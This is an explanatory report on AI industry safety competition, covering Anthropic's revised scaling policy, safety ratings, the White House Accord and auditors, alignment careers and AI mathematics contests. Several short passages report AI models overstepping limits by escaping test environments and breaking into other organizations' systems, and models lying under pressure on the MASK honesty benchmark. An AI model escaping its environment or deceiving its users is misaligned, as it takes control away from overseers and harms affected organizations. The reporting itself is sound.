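Anthropic's original framework committed the company to pausing development and deployment, which could be very expensive, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company could always revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

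Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, February 24, 2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter precautions are now mostly recommendations, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. An appendix describes three situations in which its rivals' position would affect what Anthropic does.

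| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
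| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy for the same cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The first promise resembles the behavior of the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which takes more precautions the further ahead it is. This promise will seldom apply if leads stay as short as they have been lately. The second promise is a form of conditional cooperation, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but a single reckless competitor releases Anthropic from it. The third makes the race to the top a rule, but it covers only safeguards that take little money or effort to copy.

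Anthropic's working test for "highly capable" is demanding. A model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Lifland and colleagues later estimated that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is not far below that doubling, although they used a different baseline.

Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," PC Gamer reported.

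Anthropic's announcement gives two further reasons. The company had hoped that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models arrive before the results. A single company may also be unable to take some of the planned precautions alone. The announcement cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible."

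These are good reasons to doubt that the old promise would have held, but they don't show that abandoning it early was right. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years and so were to blame for the race they now cited as an excuse. The disagreement is partly about whether other developers would slow down if one leading developer paused, or just take its customers. Nobody has tried such a pause, so there is no direct evidence.

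Version 3.0 replaces the old promise with more disclosure. Anthropic will publish a list of safety goals and publicly grade itself against them, and it will report on the risks of its models every three to six months. For some highly capable models, outside reviewers will see the risk report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. The company calls its goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared," so missing one would mainly hurt its reputation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8, so anyone who wants to hold the company to its commitments also has to track which version is in force.

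In April 2025, before Anthropic made its promises depend on competitors, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Companies had copied one another's frameworks while commitments were getting stronger, and they also had reason to copy exceptions that weakened them.

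### What customers rewarded

In the same weeks, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios reported that the Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and labeling the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of US citizens.

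Over the next few days, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart. This is the clearest sign so far that the public will reward an AI company for a refusal. The evidence is limited because a free download brings in little money and a chart position may last only days. The Pentagon also still found another supplier.

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause only days before the surge in new users, which complicates the case for a race to the top. Those users either hadn't heard about the change or didn't mind it. Far more people follow a public quarrel with the Pentagon than read an appendix about competitors. If customers reward only the stands they can see, developers have little commercial reason to keep their less visible promises.

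Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some capability in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test that developers like to advertise, which contradicts the idea that no company will do so for safety. But it lost fairly little, because the model remained competitive for ordinary work. Moonshot also published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough data and computing power can try to train the missing skills back in. Nobody has shown whether the company acted to improve its reputation, to satisfy officials or because its staff were worried.

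### Grading the companies

Public ratings are meant to make precautions as easy to compare as test scores. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents and a survey of the companies. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company from A to F in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

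| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B− | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | F | F |
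| Mistral | Not rated | F | D− | F | F |

In a race to the top, the companies at the bottom should be catching up. Of the eight that the institute graded both times, only Meta improved, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. The top grade has risen a little since the institute's 2024 assessment report, in which Anthropic led with a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower.

All nine companies scored lower on existential safety, meaning plans to keep control of very powerful AI, than on sharing information. This may be because they mostly compete on precautions that are cheap and easy to see. It may also be because nobody yet knows how to control such systems, in which case even a company that cared only about safety would get a poor grade.

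The grades depend heavily on judgment, since each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute that picked the panel has also campaigned for years to slow AI development. A company can dismiss a low grade as the opinion of its critics more easily than it can dismiss a bad crash test result. But the experts did reward conduct they could verify. For example, they ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers.

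The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, is less subjective. It measures how many of 100 items a developer discloses, such as where its training data came from and how much computing power it used. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Much of the rise came from developers giving the researchers previously unpublished information, on about 17 items each, so being scored does seem to have made them more open. The average fell to 40 in December 2025, partly because the researchers had made the questions harder and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI, but also because several developers had become more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

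SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies identify, analyze and control risks, using standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and rated none better than weak. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in October 2024.

The three schemes measure different things, and none shows the steady improvement expected from a race to the top. Anthropic comes first in both safety ratings, so other developers have had its example to copy for several years.

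### What ratings did in other industries

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers began responding to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent. For years, people often cited this as an example of the power of ratings.

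In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined the hospital admissions with more data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the restaurant grades began, so cases would have dropped afterward anyway. Neighboring counties that had not changed their grading saw the same drop. Restaurants may well have become cleaner, but it is no longer clear that the grades reduced illness. An AI company's rising safety grade would likewise be only indirect evidence that its models had become less dangerous.

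Ratings can still change how firms behave. In a 2010 study, Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel examined how several hundred American companies responded when an agency that advised ethical investors suddenly began to rate many more firms. Companies that got poor environmental ratings then reduced their toxic emissions more than companies that got better ratings or none. The response was strongest where improvement was cheap or where regulators already watched the industry closely.

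Meta's rise from a D to a D+ fits that pattern, but xAI's fall to an F does not. One difference is that a chemical company can often cut its emissions without letting a competitor overtake it, while an AI developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers.

The most worrying precedent comes from hospitals. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart-bypass patients for individual hospitals and surgeons. The rates were adjusted for how ill patients were, but imperfectly, so treating the sickest patients could still make a hospital or surgeon look worse. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that hospitals and surgeons responded partly by avoiding those patients. Sicker patients ended up with worse health and higher costs, and the economists concluded that publishing the rates had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

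A developer could do something similar by not testing for a danger it expects to find. It could also keep its riskiest model inside the company, where staff use it and outside raters never see it. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of such internal use before it becomes widespread.

### When a safety score measures ability

Even a fairly run test can reward the wrong thing. Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities showed this in a 2024 paper on "safetywashing," their word for presenting an ordinary gain in ability as progress in safety. They gave dozens of models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined each model's results into one capability score. Then they checked how closely results on each of many safety benchmarks correlated with that score.

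Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for benchmarks of truthfulness and moral knowledge. This makes sense, because a model that knows more facts repeats fewer popular mistakes, and a model that reads better is also better at recognizing what people consider wrong. A high score on either kind of benchmark doesn't show that a model will be honest or behave well. Other benchmarks had little relation to capability, including some tests of bias and of resistance to users who try to trick a model into breaking its rules. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

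A developer can raise its score on a safety benchmark that correlates with capability just by building a more powerful model, so competing for first place on that benchmark would amount to competing on capability. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report how strongly every new safety benchmark correlates with capability, and concentrate on those where scores don't rise automatically as models grow.

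MASK, a benchmark released in 2025, tests whether AI models are honest. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. A model is marked dishonest only if it contradicts its own belief, so a sincere mistake doesn't count against it. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models often lied under pressure. A developer therefore can't expect to win on MASK just by scaling up. It could still train a model to recognize the test, so raters would need to keep changing the questions.

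### Auditors and the White House Accord

Reputation depends on what outsiders can see, so customers cannot punish a company for ignoring safety warnings that only its employees have read. Before the fall of 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of test environments and reached other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on September 29 the New York Times revealed that people inside OpenAI had warned its executives about safety. The executives dismissed the warnings, and some months later the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers.

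That same day, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start."

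A stricter deal was unlikely. In May, according to Fortune (2026), Trump had called off signing an order on government review of frontier models because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead. The version he later signed made the review voluntary.

The six companies have since agreed that by December 31, 2026, each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

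The auditors' independence is also unsettled. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigor. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of the most experienced evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

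The accuracy of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just under the legal limit. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues described an experiment in which auditors were instead assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Under the accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment.

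For now, the accord can strengthen reputation as an incentive but can't replace it. The standards are internal, and a company that fails them faces embarrassment rather than a fine. That embarrassment depends on outsiders learning what the auditor found, but the accord sends the auditors' reports to the board. A published audit would be much harder to imitate with good public relations than a framework.

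Good audits could also make it easier for rivals to show restraint. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk, and audits are one of the few ways to get such evidence. However, no Chinese developer signed the accord, so auditing only the six companies would not meet that condition once a Chinese competitor had a comparable model.

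Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are considering an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokers must belong to that organization to deal with the public, and it can fine or expel them. A body with that power over AI developers could stop a careless developer from selling its model even if customers still wanted to buy it.

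## Can alignment research become a high-status career?

Researchers, like companies, compete for status. Many could work on either capabilities research, which makes AI models more powerful, or alignment research, which aims to keep models under human control and doing what people intend. If alignment brought more admiration, ambitious scientists might switch to it without becoming less ambitious.

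### How scientists earn standing

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that the main reward in science is recognition, which goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Nobody can own a law of nature, so discoverers keep only the credit, which helps explain why even Isaac Newton fought bitterly over priority. Scientists can turn that credit into citations, prizes, posts at selective institutions and the company of famous colleagues.

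In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton argued that eminent scientists get more than their share of the credit when they work with unknown scientists or independently make the same discovery. Their names also attract readers. A famous scientist who joins a young field can therefore get its papers read, while taking some of the credit that its younger members earned.

Recognition can also make up for lower pay. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that each of a group of young biologists had received. He compared offers to the same person because the ablest scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which hides the trade-off when different scientists are compared. Employers that let their scientists take part in open science offered the same person less money. An earlier version of the paper estimated the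 discount for permission to publish at about 25 percent, so a biologist might choose $75,000 and the right to publish over $100,000 without it.

An alignment group that can't match a rival's salary may therefore still attract people by letting them publish. But the pay gap can be far larger than 25 percent at the top of the AI industry. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each to work on its most powerful models.

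### A small field with many applicants

About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from roughly 300 in 2022. Their work included alignment and related subjects, such as defending models against misuse. About 500 more worked on policy and other nontechnical questions. These estimates rely on staff pages and guesses about what people do, and they probably miss some researchers inside the large companies. Even so, the field is tiny. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

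Far more people want to join alignment research than the field takes in. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers, a rate of 5.7 percent. Another 63 people whom mentors had ranked got only a place on the waiting list. Merton would have said they were in the "forty-first chair," a phrase for people as good as the members of the French Academy who never got one of its 40 seats.

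A low acceptance rate is an imperfect measure of prestige because one person can apply to many programs and reapply every year. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 percent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Still, former fellows seem to value the MATS name. In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, 32 former fellows credited the program with improving their skills and 30 with strengthening their résumés. Respondents chose to take part, so they were probably more successful than average.

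The large AI companies now run fellowships too. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65 percent have published work from the program. The stipend listed in University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* is about twice the one in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, a nonprofit program. MATS pays less but provides free housing and food.

| Fellowship | Stipend | Computing budget per fellow |
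|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month | About $15,000 a month |
| Astra | $8,400 a month | About $15,000 a month for empirical work |
| MATS | $19,200 for the program | $24,000 for the program |

These are wages for beginners. The pay of permanent safety and capabilities staff is harder to compare because job advertisements give wide salary ranges and usually leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

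Alignment has also gained standing among established scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build a safer kind of AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the same award, has long dismissed their worst fears, so a young researcher can find an eminent scientist on either side.

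Machine-learning conferences have given some of their top awards to papers on alignment, a subject on which hardly anyone could have built an academic career twenty years ago. Akbir Khan and colleagues won a best-paper award at ICML in 2024 for a study in which two AI models argued for opposite answers to a question before a judge who knew less than they did. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. At ICLR in 2025, one of three outstanding-paper awards went to a study showing that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a model's answer, which makes the training easy to undo.

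### Prizes and grants

Sponsors have tried to speed this up with prize money. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, asked for ways to make a model's answers match what it has learned, even when a false answer would look better to the people training it. None of the 197 proposals it received solved the problem, but it paid out $274,000, mostly in prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 for promising ideas.

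The Inverse Scaling Prize, held in 2022 and 2023, rewarded tasks on which bigger models do worse, because such tasks might reveal dangers that grow with scale. The judges gave 11 third prizes and no first or second prize. When researchers at Google tried the winning tasks on larger models, only four of the 11 still showed the pattern, so most of the contest's findings were soon out of date.

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety divided $250,000 in prize money among eight safety benchmarks. Government institutes and developers have used some of them, including Cybench, a test of hacking skill. But Cybench was public and in use before it won, so the prize can't explain its early success. Academic fields often grow after a prize, but there have been too few alignment prizes to tell whether they had that effect.

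Grants have involved far more money. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

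AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information shape behavior, and the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who want to make the results of AI training more predictable. All four were already eminent in other subjects and had plenty of other things to work on, so their interest is better evidence of alignment's standing than a beginner's application, though it doesn't show that they gave up capabilities research.

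LawZero also won a grant, and Bengio sits on the project's advisory board. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the proposals, and LawZero may well have deserved its grant. But Merton would have expected money to reach famous people first.

The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, AISI had told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A professor can finish one project on a single grant, but a doctoral student choosing a specialty needs to believe there will be money and jobs in five years.

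Industry has its own, smaller grant program. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, received funding for software that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming.

### The rise and end of Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI tried to give alignment a high rank inside the company by announcing a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a respected alignment researcher. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

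Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team, which had lasted less than a year. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the promised share. The team had a famous leader, a grand goal and worldwide publicity, but product teams still got chips ahead of it.

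On April 6, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, to run from September until the following February. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved both Superalignment and a team preparing for highly capable AI. The program must have taken more than a few hours to design, so the report probably did not prompt it, though it may have affected the timing. Fellows get a stipend, mentors and computing support, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. This will make it hard for them to study unreleased models, which may be the ones that most need study.

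### Does admiration attract the right people?

Once a career is admired, some people will choose it for the admiration. One veteran of the field complained in 2025 that the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity. A leader of the program replied that this figure was wrong and that fellows' technical ability had kept rising. Both could be right about the trend, since they value different things. The falling acceptance rate doesn't show who is right, because a more prestigious program also attracts more people who are good at appearing to be what its selectors want.

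For its main research track, MATS narrowed the pool of summer 2026 applicants with a formula that weighted research skill at 50 percent, technical execution at 35 percent and soft skills at 15 percent. Language models scored the applicants, and the formula had no separate weight for concern about AI risk. However, applicants had described their motivation at an earlier stage, and MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* explains that mentors rate fellows on commitment to the mission once they arrive.

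Researchers' motives may not matter much. Plenty of scientists want fame, and Merton's account of science allows for it, because a scientist who wants lasting credit has to produce something that others can check and use. A mathematician who wants fame, for example, still needs a valid proof. But alignment researchers often can't check the result they care about most. Nobody can yet test whether a method will control a system far more capable than any that exists, so a researcher can become famous for a method that later fails to control one.

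The same difficulty favors work that is quick to publish. Anthropic's fellows aim to produce a public output, such as a paper, in four months, and OpenAI expects its fellows to finish with a paper, benchmark or dataset. This gives them good reason to choose a neat experiment over a hard question that may lead nowhere. But publishing lets outsiders spot mistakes, and a beginner with nothing to show may never get another post. One MATS mentor has tried choosing fellows who are happy to spend the whole program thinking. Longer grants would help more, because they let people fail for a while.

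### Skills that work on both sides

Alignment researchers learn to train and steer large models, skills that capabilities teams also need. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system from human judgments of its behavior, partly as a step toward safe AI. OpenAI later used the method to make its language models follow instructions. People preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger. The method also helped make ChatGPT a success.

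Christiano has replied that companies would soon have found something similar, and that researchers needed the method to study harder alignment problems. The first claim is plausible, because the idea was fairly simple and valuable to any company selling a chatbot. For the same reason, safety researchers can't count on a useful technique being used only for safety.

Researchers can move between safety and capabilities work as easily as techniques can. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in safety and security, but also in reinforcement learning and in making AI systems run faster. Of Superalignment's two leaders, Leike joined Anthropic to continue his alignment research, while Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superhuman AI and make it safe. He may succeed at both, but his departure added a competitor to the race to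 build superhuman AI.

Nobody has measured how many alignment researchers would otherwise be doing capabilities work. MATS reports that three-quarters of its pre-2026 alumni now work on AI alignment, transparency or security, but some would have done so without the program, and others might have become physicists or ordinary programmers. Even if a few hundred had come from capabilities teams, the largest companies could probably have replaced most of them. The best reason to make alignment research admired is that more good researchers may find better precautions, which would be worth having even if the companies raced just as hard.

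### Speaking out from inside

Many of the most admired jobs in alignment research are at the companies whose products the field is meant to make safe. Over 35 percent of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there full time. People who hold or want these jobs have reason to be careful about criticizing the companies, and money can make this worse. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' vested shares if they refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report.

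Insiders can see models and decisions that outside critics only guess at, and a company that relies on famous researchers has to worry about losing them. Leike's resignation made news around the world because people in the field respected him, and he had a new job within two weeks. A junior researcher who resigned over the same complaint would have drawn less attention and received fewer offers. California's SB 53 gives some employees of frontier developers legal protection when they report serious dangers, which should matter most to people without Leike's reputation. Grants from governments and universities also help, because they let researchers have good careers without joining a developer.

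### Who gets the credit when AI does the research?

Superalignment's plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run many copies of it. If anyone succeeds, the supply of alignment results could grow enormously, and being first with an ordinary result would bring little status. This would hurt beginners most, because models would take over the small experiments that beginners now use to prove themselves. Employers in the field already report a greater shortage of experienced people than of newcomers.

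An AI model has no career, and in 2023 the journals Nature and Science ruled out AI systems as authors because software can't take responsibility for a paper. Credit will probably go to the people who chose the question, checked the answer or paid for the computing. Checking could become the most admired part of the work, and it should if models produce more plausible arguments than anyone has time to read. But if the Matthew effect holds, much of the credit will go to whichever famous scientist or company has its name on the project.

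Access to models would then matter more than talent. Anthropic already budgets nearly as much for a fellow's computing as for the fellow's stipend, and a company can give its own staff far more computing, along with models that outsiders can't use. The developer with the most capable model would also have the best automated alignment researcher, so a scientist who wanted to lead in safety would have a strong reason to join whoever was ahead in the capabilities race.

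## When does an admired contest speed up dangerous AI capabilities?

A mathematics contest between AI developers could speed up dangerous capabilities, because developers compete with models, and a model that has become better at mathematics may also have become better at something dangerous. Mathematics otherwise seems ideal for a harmless contest, since proofs injure nobody, everyone can use them, and mathematicians have competed for honor for centuries with little damage.

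A public target, such as a benchmark score or a famous unsolved problem, attracts researchers who would enjoy the challenge, and the publicity for reaching it gives developers a reason to spend computing power on it. They look for training methods that raise a model's score. Methods that work only on the target have no wider effect, but if they improve reasoning in general, the developer will use them in its next product, which most people will use for tasks unrelated to the contest.

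In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested how far AI models' skill in mathematics carries over to other tasks. They examined more than 20 openly available models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little at other tasks. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Learning by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, also improved the model at other tasks, while learning to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them. The models were fairly small, but the leading developers rely heavily on trial-and-error training.

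### From school problems to Navier–Stokes

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six hard problems each July. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached a silver-medal score with two specialized systems, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold with 35 points out of 42, using general language models that read the problems in English and kept to the students' time limit. OpenAI announced its score first, using former medalists as graders. Google waited two days for the official graders, and Demis Hassabis said his lab had respected the organizers' wish that the students be celebrated first.

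The next target was FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original problems written by professional mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. OpenAI had paid for the original benchmark and had access to most of its problems, but many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and had solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

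Developers then turned to unsolved problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up," reaching infinite speed in finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but "not without controversy."

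OpenAI began the effort because of a rumor about a competitor. According to the announcement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI heard on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set its newest internal model to work on all those still open. The agents finished the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to convert it into a form a computer could check. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent "millions of dollars." If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about 100 years. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

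A month later, such results had become much cheaper. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. The model fully solved 63 percent of these 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27 percent, though OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the proofs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000.

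### The quarrel over credit

Mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had collaborated privately for almost a year on closely related problems. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually acknowledged that it had sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. He also questioned whether the drafts they had put into Codex could have helped OpenAI's model.

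OpenAI says it did not look at their data. Mills quotes it as admitting that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. But Live Science reported that OpenAI ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts in the preceding two months, which included the breakthrough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the two approaches appeared to be different. Even similar approaches would not prove copying, because both sides could have built on the same published work.

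The commercial rivalry made the quarrel harder to settle. Buckmaster alleges that an OpenAI researcher wanted Alpöge left off a joint paper because of who employed him. Both sides then published quickly. Willison describes Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers on related equations as a hasty version of their work. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that 25 Fields Medalists signed a letter on September 11 criticizing AI laboratories for putting competitive speed ahead of checking, attribution and passing on mathematical understanding.

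The contest continued on November 20, when Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, according to the mathematician Terence Tao. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. Both proofs relied heavily on AI, and a computer can check them. The contest answered two hard questions, which a mathematician could reasonably call a success, but it did badly as a way to calm a rivalry because it gave people at OpenAI and Anthropic a new grievance.

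### What else the models could do

Much of the internet's security relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, points out that this difficulty is an assumption. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and good mathematicians are skilled at finding shortcuts.

OpenAI's October papers alarmed some of the world's leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*, although the papers contained no method for breaking into anything. Roberts (2026), in *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts*, explains that the cryptographers were worried about the model itself, since a system that can solve hundreds of old problems might also find flaws in algorithms that experts have long considered sound.

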